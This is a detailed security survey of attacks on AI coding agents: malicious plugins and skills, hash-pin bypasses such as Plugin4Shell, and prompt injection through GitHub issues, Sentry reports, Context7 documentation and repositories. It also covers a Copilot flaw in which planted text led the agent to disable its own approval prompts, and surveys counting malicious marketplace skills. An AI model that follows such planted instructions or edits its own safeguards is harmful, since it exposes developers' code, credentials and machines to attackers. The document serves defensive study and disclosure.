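The model had no part in the first step, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would have refused the upload but left the developer with weakened settings. Without the hook, Claude Code would have shown its usual approval prompt, and the developer might have noticed an unfamiliar address.

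The hook runs with the developer's permissions, so it could have collected and uploaded the files without the model. PromptArmor used prompt injection mainly to conceal the theft, because conventional security tools look for data-stealing code and this plugin contained none.

PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of project code. It says that Claude, under the team's supervision, also opened connections that give an outsider control of the machine, but the team didn't build a complete attack around this. PromptArmor lists deleting files and writing malware only as further possibilities.

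The attack also depends on someone installing the plugin. PromptArmor created a GitHub account that imitated Anthropic's, and several people invited it to collaborate on their projects, one of them private. One prominent registry searched GitHub for new marketplaces every hour and listed them automatically. Another accepted submissions from anyone and stated that it didn't verify individual plugins. Criminals have bought a top search result to reach people looking for Claude plugins, 404 Media reported in *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*.

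PromptArmor reports that it received no response from Anthropic. There may have been no single bug to fix, because Anthropic's documentation lists managing permissions as an intended use of hooks. Red Hat describes the underlying problem as one of consent. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, but the developer approved only the installation and not each of these steps.

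### A plugin that chose the developer's dependencies

Developers now often ask an agent to install the third-party libraries that most programs rely on. *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) showed how a plugin can take over this task. Abutbul works at Prompt Security, part of the security company SentinelOne, and published the demonstration on 5 January 2026.

The attacker controls an unofficial marketplace and a plugin advertised as keeping a project's Python libraries secure and fixed at known versions. The developer adds the marketplace, installs the plugin and later asks Claude Code to add httpx, a common library for making web requests. The agent uses the plugin's skill, which fetches httpx from the attacker's source instead of the official package index. The altered library works normally, so the agent's example code runs and the developer has no obvious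 reason to investigate. The terminal may show the unusual source, but only among many lines of routine output.

The skill also edits the project's list of dependencies so that later installations use the altered version. Abutbul says such a library could steal environment variables, watch the program's web traffic or hide a backdoor. The attacker's code runs in the developer's program, not just in the agent's session, and removing the plugin wouldn't remove the installed library. If the team shares the dependency list, colleagues who have never used the plugin could receive the same library.

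Abutbul writes that this is "not prompt manipulation" but compromised automation, though the distinction is less clear than he suggests. He describes the skill as a tool that the agent calls, but skills in Claude Code consist mainly of instructions to the model. If the skill's text named the attacker's source, the model followed a planted instruction, unless the source was chosen by ordinary code in a script within the skill. His written account doesn't make clear which happened, and he himself classifies the attack partly as a hijacking of the agent's goal.

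A reader couldn't tell from the skill's text alone whether it was malicious, because a legitimate skill for a company with a private package index would also redirect installations to an unfamiliar address.

Abutbul reports no vendor response and says the problem isn't specific to Claude Code, since OpenAI has adopted a similar design. He and PromptArmor used marketplaces they had set up themselves, so neither demonstration shows that a malicious plugin would get through Anthropic's own review. Anthropic says it checks each version of a plugin before it goes live in its directory. In *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, it also warns users that it can't verify that plugins will work as intended "or that they won't change".

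### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces handle changes to a plugin by pinning it to a specific version. Git identifies each saved state of the code, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can review one commit and record its hash, and the agent should then install exactly that code.

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce the pin properly (*Plugin4Shell*). Each agent requested the pinned commit from git but never checked that the code it received matched that commit.

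In three of the agents, the fault came from an ambiguity in git. Git allows a branch, which is a separate line of work in a repository, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that git silently chooses the branch when a name could mean either. Whoever controls the repository can therefore name a branch after the reviewed commit's hash, so that a request for that commit returns other code and the agent still reports a successful installation at the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but a similar ambiguity over a different name kept the correct code from being written to disk.

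The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, either as an author who behaves well until the plugin is popular or by taking over someone else's repository. In separate research, AIR counted 925 skills hijacked through such takeovers. The developer only needs to have installed the plugin at some point. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step and installs the replacement. AIR calls this "zero-click" because the developer does nothing at the time of the attack.

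The replacement code runs with the developer's permissions, and the attack doesn't require prompt injection. Plugin4Shell is a failure of file integrity, which hashes are supposed to guarantee. It can also deliver prompt injection, because an attacker who can replace a plugin's code can also replace its skills and tool descriptions. A marketplace might correctly judge a skill harmless after reviewing every line, but the agent would load different text.

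This problem has an exact solution, unlike the question of what a skill's instructions mean. After fetching the code, the agent compares the commit it has with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Constantin describes the fix as a single line.

### Which agents are fixed, and who was exposed

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and reported it to the four vendors in June, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. Constantin's article of 21 September gives the same status for each product as Help Net Security does.

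| Agent | Fix as of 21 September 2026 | Are plugins hosted on GitHub exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | No |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | No |
| GitHub Copilot | None | No |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, as Google is retiring it | Yes |

The third column explains an apparent disagreement between AIR and GitHub. As ilsoftware.it reported in *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub says its platform already blocks branch names that imitate a commit's hash. AIR replies that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Both statements are correct. Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow such names. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is safe from this attack, but Copilot still doesn't check what it installs. The same is true of unpatched versions of Claude Code and Codex.

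Blocking branch names doesn't help users of Gemini CLI, because its flaw involves a different name. Google advises them to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use the pinning system that the attack relies on. Antigravity therefore avoids the flaw, but it also lacks the protection that pins were meant to provide.

AIR's own remarks about hosting show that its claim that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in these agents "is exposed" is too broad. For example, Anthropic asks developers to submit plugins to its directory from a GitHub repository, where the attack on Claude Code wouldn't work. AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents is probably an estimate of how many people use these products, not of how many had a plugin that someone could replace.

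AIR also says that its hijacked-skills research and Plugin4Shell together prove the whole attack chain, but the two only combine when the hijacked repository is on a host that allows the misleading name, or when the victim uses Gemini CLI. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although Invariant had described approved MCP servers changing their tools 17 months earlier. AIR adds that customers of its own marketplace and filter weren't affected. None of this undermines the central finding, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products.

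If a plugin isn't pinned to a specific version, an attacker doesn't need a flaw like Plugin4Shell. Red Hat describes plugin installations that take the current contents of the repository's main branch, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

### A pinned server with changing parts

Pinning an MCP server to an exact release can still leave its dependencies free to change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an example that James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found in the company's lab. An administrator had configured an MCP server to run one exact release. The release stayed the same over five weeks, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies.

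The program that launched the server fixed the server's version but ignored the project's list of exact dependency versions, so it fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption. The MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, so a malicious update to any of those packages would have run with access to those systems.

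Nobody attacked the server, and the changes Lagermann found were ordinary updates. But the set-up seems common. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues, and the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. After Lagermann notified the maintainers and the services that list the servers, one company added the issue to its security review and another began repackaging its server. Corelight's test suggests that the changes came from unfrozen dependencies. When it froze the dependencies of five servers as well, their package lists stayed the same through 457 starts.

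### Abandoned names in Anthropic's community marketplace

A marketplace entry usually identifies a plugin's repository by its GitHub account and project names. If the owner renames or deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the old name, and the entry will then point to a stranger's repository.

Forte Group's *When Nothing in the Repository Appears Malicious* recounts how an unnamed security researcher tested this on Anthropic's community marketplace. Forte Group, a software consultancy that sells advice on using agents safely, cautions that much of its information came from security newsletters, not from the original disclosures. The marketplace lists outside developers' plugins that have passed Anthropic's automated scans and internal review, according to SourcePulse's *claude-plugins-community*, and Anthropic updates the list every night.

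The researcher searched the marketplace's entries for accounts that no longer existed under their old names, found one and registered the old name. The researcher then created a repository with the plugin's old name and copied the genuine project into it. This gives the attacker control of an address that a reviewed entry still points to. The attack only works if the user opens the plugin's entry and either installs the plugin or follows the entry's link.

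Installing the plugin from the new repository failed because the marketplace had pinned the plugin to a commit, and the recreated repository couldn't reproduce the pinned hash. The pin stopped a new owner from passing off other code as the reviewed plugin, which Plugin4Shell prevented it from doing elsewhere.

The pin didn't cover the entry's "Open Homepage" link, which took users to the researcher's repository without a warning. A real attacker could have put malicious installation instructions there, although users would still have had to follow them. The researcher also suggested that the automated process that updates the pins might accept a malicious commit from a new owner. Forte Group presents this as plausible, but the researcher doesn't seem to have tried it. The demonstrated attack therefore gained only a trusted link to a page that the attacker controls, not access to the user's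 machine.

Anthropic classified the report as out of scope. It does not accept reports of dependency hijacking, and it regarded the remaining risk as social engineering, because the attacker still has to trick a person. That reasonably describes what the researcher showed. But a user who opens a link inside an official installer has little reason to suspect that the page belongs to someone else, and Anthropic could check for renamed accounts more easily than its users can.

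*Plugin repository hijacked*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, describes an older case that shows the risk of not pinning a plugin to a commit. After the plugin's maintainer renamed an account, another user recreated the repository under the old name and put unrelated code there. Websites that still fetched the plugin from the old address were affected, though the code turned out to be a harmless proof of concept. CraftedSignal (2026) describes the same weakness in agent skills and recommends pinning them to a commit and watching for changes in the repository's ownership.

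A name can also mislead users when nobody has abandoned it. Oren Yomtov of Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity recommended extensions that didn't exist, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The three editors had inherited a list of recommendations from Microsoft's VS Code but used a different marketplace, where the publishers' names were still unclaimed. Help Net Security reported in *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* that 23 plugins on ClawHub used the registry's official name prefixes although unrelated accounts owned them. ClawHub made changes after the disclosure. In both cases, pinning the plugin would not have helped a new user, because the pin would have fixed it to the wrong publisher's code.

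### A malicious server outside the threat model

Vendors often treat attacks by publishers as out of scope, arguing that the developer chose to trust the publisher. A flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, shows how this position can affect users even when the vendor fixes the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports findings by Pillar Security, another AI security company.

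An attacker who controlled a remote MCP server could run any command on a developer's machine if the developer connected OpenCode to the server and began signing in. The attack worked on Windows and on Windows Subsystem for Linux, because OpenCode passed a web address supplied by the server to the Windows command shell without sanitizing it. As with Plugin4Shell, the model played no part in the attack.

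Pillar reported the flaw at the end of August 2026. About a month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers are "outside their threat model". It still fixed the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, but published no security advisory and requested no CVE number. Pillar itself disclosed the flaw on 19 October. Companies commonly rely on software that checks their installed programs against published advisories, and it couldn't flag vulnerable versions of OpenCode without one.

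## Demonstrated attacks through retrieved files, issues and error reports

An attacker can sometimes manipulate a coding agent without getting the developer to install anything malicious. Coding agents constantly fetch text as they work, much of it through services that developers have good reason to trust, and many of those services also accept text from strangers. In the attacks below, an outsider's text reached the agent through a trusted service, and the agent treated the text as being as trustworthy as the service.

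| What the agent reads | Who can write it | A request that leads the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues on a public GitHub repository | Anyone with a GitHub account | "Look at the open issues" |
| Reports in Sentry, an error-monitoring service | Anyone who copies a key from the company's website | "Fix the unresolved errors" |
| Library documentation from Context7, a lookup service for agents | Before a fix, anyone who registered a library | "How do I use this library?" |
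| A cloned repository | Its maintainers | "Get this project running" |

### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's general-purpose app, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user had one public repository and several private ones. The attacker opened an issue on the public repository that appeared to ask for more recognition for the project's author.

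The user then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant calls this a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub server, but also says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also found no bug in the server, which has the same access as the user's account. The agent could read private repositories that the attacker couldn't, which makes it a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler.

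Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the case to illustrate what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The GitHub server provided all three by itself. Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft. Invariant, which sells a product that enforces such restrictions, suggests limiting each session to one repository, though this would also block legitimate work across repositories.

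Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking what they approve, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow", though the demonstration doesn't show how many do. A user who read the prompts would have had a fair chance of noticing this attack, because the agent had no reason to open a private project to answer a question about a public one.

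The Hacker News (2025) describes PromptPwnd, a class of flaws in agents connected to GitHub Actions or GitLab pipelines, which run jobs automatically in response to repository events. Projects use such agents to sort new issues and label pull requests, so a stranger could open an issue that both starts the agent and gives it instructions, without a developer's involvement.

### A false error report

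When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page's code can send an error report to Sentry for the site's developers to investigate. This requires a key called a DSN, which any visitor can copy from the page's code. Sentry documents this as safe because the key only lets its holder submit reports, not read them.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) showed how this arrangement can give an outsider control of a coding agent. Tenet, which specialises in securing AI agents, calls the attack "agentjacking":

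1. The attacker copies the key from the company's website.
2. The attacker submits a report of an error that never happened, with a false section on how to resolve it.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
4. The agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker has formatted the text so that it looks like Sentry's own repair guidance.
5. The agent runs the recommended command, which downloads the attacker's software and runs it with the developer's permissions.

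The software can then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The attacker never contacts the developer or breaks into Sentry.

The agent acts on the planted text even though it arrives as a tool result, the role with the least authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, probably in part because the developer had asked for a repair and the error report seemed to supply one. An agent told to ignore untrusted data still has to recognize that a report from the company's own monitoring service is untrusted.

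Tenet reports an 85% success rate. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this comes from tests against more than 100 real-world targets, with agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Accounts differ on what the 100 refers to. Hyrax (2026), a company blog relaying Tenet's findings, describes tests across more than 100 organisations with an 85% success rate. TechSpective (2026) says that agents at more than 100 organisations acted on the false report, which would require at least 118 attempts at that rate. The news reports don't give the number of attempts or a rate for each agent.

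Failed attacks inside other companies are also hard to measure. Tenet could detect a success when its test software ran, but it could not tell an agent that read the report and ignored it from one that never opened it. The 85% figure is therefore more likely to describe agents that had retrieved the report than all the organisations an attacker might try.

The 2,388 organisations that Tenet counted as exposed are a different group, and Tenet did not show that their agents would obey a false report. According to Hyrax, Tenet found them by searching public code and an index of internet scans for usable Sentry keys. Only 71 of them appear in Tranco's list of the million most popular websites. For the attack to work, an organisation must also have connected an agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands, and someone must ask the agent to look at the errors. The count doesn't take any of these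 conditions into account. It also isn't an upper limit, because any company that uses Sentry on a public website publishes such a key.

Some coverage made the results sound stronger. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that one injection took over all the coding agents at a company worth $250 billion, while TechSpective mentions one agent there. CPO Magazine also says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

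Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string, which an attacker can avoid by using different text. Sentry has a point about the root cause, because a service that accepts reports from every visitor's browser can't reliably detect fake ones. But its MCP server could label the fields that outsiders fill in and stop their formatting from imitating Sentry's guidance, although the agent might still follow a plainly worded recommendation.

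Tenet's title claims that nothing catches the attack, since every step uses authorised access. This is a fair criticism of firewalls and login controls, which look for unauthorised access, but it is too strong as a general claim. An approval prompt could show the developer that the agent is about to download an unfamiliar package, and network limits could block the download.

### Documentation with instructions for the agent

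Context7, a service from Upstash, gives agents current documentation for software libraries through an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads.

Context7 let a library's maintainers add "custom rules", which are instructions for AI assistants, such as a warning to avoid an outdated function. Researchers at Noma Labs found that the service delivered these rules to agents without filtering them. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could register a library and write malicious rules for it. Noma demonstrated the attack with a poisoned library entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, after a routine documentation request, the agent could send out credentials from the project's environment files and delete files on the developer's machine.

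The developer in this attack has installed a genuine server from an honest company, so checking the server's hash wouldn't reveal the problem. The attacker presumably still has to get the agent to look up the poisoned library, which would be harder than getting it to look up a popular one.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck scored the impact as none on Context7 itself and high on the systems connected to it. Attacks of this kind typically have this split, so the company best placed to fix the flaw isn't the one harmed by it.

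Upstash responded by adding filters. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports no confirmed use of the flaw by attackers at the time of disclosure. Like a skill scanner, the filters have difficulty telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones, because Upstash built the custom rules to carry instructions.

Attackers can also place malicious instructions on an ordinary web page. The Hacker News describes a case in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, in which a poisoned web source led Gemini to collect credentials and code and send them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site.

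### A repository that looks harmless

A repository can lead an agent to run harmful code even if none of its files contain that code. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The attacker in their demonstration controls only a public repository and a DNS record.

The developer clones the repository and asks Claude Code to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes and installs the required packages. When it tries to use the program, it gets an error message with the command it must run first to initialise the project. Many genuine projects work this way, and the agent runs the command. This starts a script that looks up what appears to be a configuration value in the attacker's address record and executes whatever comes back. In the demonstration, this opened a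 connection that let the attacker type commands on the machine as the developer. The terminal showed two lines of routine setup messages.

The attacker can change the harmful content by editing the address record, without touching the repository, so inspecting the project can't show what it will run later. Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever detect the payload.

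This is true of the final payload but not of the whole attack. The repository contains a script that downloads text from an outside source and executes it. A careful reviewer would question that script without knowing what the text contained, and a scanner could search for the pattern. Claude Code could also have read the script before running it, but in this demonstration it didn't examine the script closely enough. Hall and Engelbrecht report no success rate.

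It is also debatable how much of this attack is prompt injection. The error message was accurate, since the program did need initialising, and a person who followed the same setup notes would have run the same script. But the agent treats the error as routine and fixes it without telling the developer what the fix involves, which removes a chance for someone to become suspicious.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script downloads. Showing the script is fairly easy, but the download is harder because the attacker could return something harmless for inspection and something else a moment later. The harness would have to save the inspected copy and run only that.

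An attacker can sometimes run commands through a repository without misleading the model. The Hacker News lists a flaw in Codex, CVE-2025-61260, that caused the program to run commands from a project's configuration files at start-up without asking the user. Anyone who could alter those files could choose the commands.

### An agent that could switch off its own approval prompts

In the GitHub and Sentry cases, the services could do little about how an agent interprets text. Microsoft had a more specific problem to fix in GitHub Copilot, which gave the agent a permission that undermined its other safeguards.

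*GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains the flaw, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot's agent in VS Code needed the user's approval to run shell commands, but it could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved the changes to disk immediately. VS Code kept some of its settings in a file in that folder, and one experimental setting, available in the normal version of the editor, turned off every approval prompt.

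The planted text could be in a source file, a web page, an issue or tool output. It led the agent to change that setting, and the change took effect at once. The agent could then run any command the text specified, which let an attacker who could influence file edits run programs as the developer.

The approval prompt was the only safeguard against the planted text causing the agent to run shell commands, and it offered no real protection if the agent could edit the file that controlled it. A more cautious model might have refused to make the edit, but the prompt was supposed to protect users when the model did not refuse.

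The blog's demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. It also connected the machine to a remote server that could send it more commands. A version with invisible text in the source file worked several times but was less reliable, and models often refuse such text.

The blog's author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said it was already tracking the issue and fixed it in its August security release. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzouk seems to have found it independently. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) shows that Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, and listed it as not exploited.

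The official record explains the flaw poorly. GCVE (2025) classes it as command injection, which usually means that a program has inserted untrusted characters into a command, but the blog describes an agent with permission to edit its own safeguards. The record also lists Visual Studio 2022, fixed in version 17.14.12, although the demonstration used VS Code, a separate product.

Before the fix, the blog's author told Microsoft about other sensitive files the agent could write to, including one that defines automated tasks. An agent could also add a malicious MCP server to the project's settings or loosen the settings of another agent using the same folder. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison lists the Copilot flaw in a series of findings from August 2025 and describes it as "another attack" that works by editing a configuration file. Vendors can close this route by finding and protecting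 all such files.

### Old editor features with a new user

In wider research he called IDEsaster, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws over six months in AI coding products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. When The Hacker News reported the work in December 2025, 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers.

The attacks combine planted text and the agent's automatically approved actions with a legitimate feature of the editor. In one example, the agent reads a sensitive file, then writes a data file that refers to a format definition on the attacker's server. The editor automatically fetches the definition, and its request leaks the sensitive data. A harness that checks only the agent's network requests would miss the theft, because the editor makes the connection.

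Another attack goes through the project's editor settings. Code editors often run helper programs, such as error checkers, and these settings can specify where to find them. If the agent changes that location to a file with malicious code, the editor runs the code itself. This attack has the same CVE number as Copilot's approval flaw, but it doesn't involve the approval setting, so protecting that setting alone would not have stopped it.

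The settings attacks work only if the agent can write files without approval. The Hacker News reports that these products allow this by default for files in the project folder, so the attacks don't require the developer to choose a risky mode. Marzouk argues that makers of AI editors left the underlying editor out of their threat models and treated its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". Those features were reasonably safe when a person decided what to write in the settings, but an agent can change the settings by following instructions in a stranger's text.

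Marzouk's total of more than 30 counts the same weakness separately in each product, so it is higher than the number of different techniques he found. But the repetition supports his argument that the problem lies in a shared design. He told The Hacker News that every AI editor he tested was vulnerable to attack chains that worked across products. Several vendors released fixes with CVE numbers, while Claude Code's maker addressed two of the attacks with a security warning.

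Marzouk advises developers to use AI editors only with projects and files they trust. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature supports this by asking whether the user trusts a folder's authors. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack through a file's name. The vendor declined to fix the problem, saying Workspace Trust should prevent such an attack. Unlike the flaw that switched off Copilot's prompts, this one still required the victim to approve actions inadvertently, which may explain why the vendor treated it differently. But a developer who trusts a project's authors enough to open their code hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent follow instructions in a file name, and many projects contain files from contributors the developer has never heard of.

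## Marketplace surveys and recorded attacks

Surveys of public marketplaces in 2026 found that anywhere from 0.16% to nearly half of skills were bad. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the surveys counted as bad. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, though its publisher may have meant no harm. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that a scanner associates with attacks. A skill is confirmed malicious only when someone has examined it or watched it run and found deliberate abuse.

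### Three totals from one scan

The security company Snyk published its ToxicSkills survey on 5 February 2026. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, using fixed rules and language models as judges. They then checked some of the flagged skills by hand.

| Finding | Skills | Share |
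|---|---|---|
| At least one security issue of any severity | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed malicious by hand | 76 | 1.9% |

A critical issue means that the scanner detected prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Lesser issues include careless handling of passwords and fetching web content that strangers can edit. About 18% of ClawHub's skills fetched such content, often because that was their purpose. The first row therefore combines attacks with careless practices and risks that come with a skill's normal function.

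The table in Snyk's (2026) announcement of the survey lists 76 malicious payloads, and the scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The headline lists 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills, but those figures are the number and share of skills with any flaw.

The 76 is also an incomplete count, because the team didn't have time to review every flagged skill and missed some malicious ones. But the team counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account, and one account had produced more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

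### Counting malicious skills

Days before Snyk's report, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from what looked like a single campaign. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi doesn't formally define "malicious", but the skills it describes install malware, open a backdoor or steal keys. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

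Koi's first count of malicious skills is more than four times Snyk's, although both companies examined much the same marketplace in the same week. Snyk's unfinished review probably explains most of the gap. Snyk's scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to the 11.9% that Koi called malicious.

The highest count comes from Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company. Its *ClawHavoc* lists 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical records up to 5 February, including packages the marketplace had already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded them, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067. Antiy doesn't say whether it counted several versions of one skill as separate packages, which might explain some of the difference from Koi's count. The total can't be turned into a percentage, because the 3,498 skills ClawHub listed when Antiy published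 were counted after a mass removal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, used a stricter test. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index skills on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. To count as malicious, a skill had to show a harmful behaviour, such as stealing passwords or hiding a function, and its implementation had to indicate intentional abuse. The team narrowed the collection in three steps:

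1. Pattern matching, with a language model to read the instructions, picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The team ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake keys and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the 605 skills that failed the last step were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and software for testing a company's defences, so the 157 are unlikely to include a harmless skill. The team probably missed some malicious ones, though, because it stopped each run after 60 seconds. It later reviewed 413 of the rejected candidates and found that about 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, there would be roughly 80 such attacks among all the rejected candidates. Another 93% of those reviewed contained triggers that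 hadn't fired within the 60 seconds, and the paper doesn't report how many of those would have done harm.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey, covers 66,157 skills from ClawHub. The team used a scanner that traced how data moves between a skill's instructions and its code, then ran and manually audited the candidates, confirming 627 as malicious. In a smaller audit, *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills as likely malicious.

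| Survey | Source of the skills | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76, review unfinished | 1.9% |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's history to 5 February 2026 | Not stated | 1,184 packages | Unknown |
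| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, published October 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | OpenClaw skills | 2,556 | 49 "likely" | 1.9% |

The share of malicious skills on ClawHub appears to have fallen during the year, possibly because the marketplace removed the early malicious uploads while honest publishers kept adding skills. The surveys' methods differ too much to measure the fall. Survey dates also affect the results a great deal, because attackers upload in bulk. According to Antiy CERT, seven attackers published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. A survey two days earlier would have found almost none of these, and one made after a clean-up would have found only what the moderators had missed. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's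 first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

A few attackers can also account for most of the malicious skills in a survey. One actor made 54.1% of those that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, by filling in the same template with the names of 85 well-known brands. Counting actors instead of skills would make the problem look much smaller.

These surveys may also include researchers' own tests. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the threat with a presentation skill that they describe as a real-world malicious skill. It tells the agent to back up each edited file and sends the file to a server whose name contains "skillject", the name of the attack system that Jia and colleagues built. The skill therefore looks like an experiment that ended up in public, though Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it is one of the 627.

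These shares don't measure a developer's chance of installing a bad skill, because people don't pick skills at random. Snyk's critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The highest shares came from ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, a personal assistant. The registries that index skills for coding agents had the lowest share, although that survey also applied the strictest test.

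### Malware and planted instructions

Most of the skills in the ClawHavoc campaign tricked users into installing ordinary malware. Their professional-looking documentation listed a helper program as a prerequisite. Windows users had to download an archive that was password-protected to keep antivirus software from scanning its contents, and Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools in the campaign and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own.

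The other six skills that Koi found used different methods. Three asked for a fake authentication tool. Two performed a genuine market search but had a backdoor hidden in the working code that opened during normal use. The last claimed to report the weather but read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms for *MalSkillBench*. Of these, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite and 81% came from two accounts. They describe prompt injection as nearly absent. Yet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that 91% of their 76 malicious skills used prompt injection, and that all of them also contained malicious code.

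The contradiction seems to arise mainly because the sources classify attacks differently. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. In one published Snyk scan result, the scanner reported prompt injection because a skill's prerequisites contained a disguised download command. Guo and colleagues would normally call that a fake dependency, though they also use a fake prerequisite as their example of how social engineering has moved from people to agents.

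A fake prerequisite can deceive either the user or the agent. Koi and Antiy describe a person following the instructions, while Guo and colleagues describe the agent following them. Nobody has reported how often each happened. The same malware ended up on the machine either way, but the model followed a planted instruction only if the agent ran the command. If the user pasted it, the model's only possible fault was passing on the documentation.

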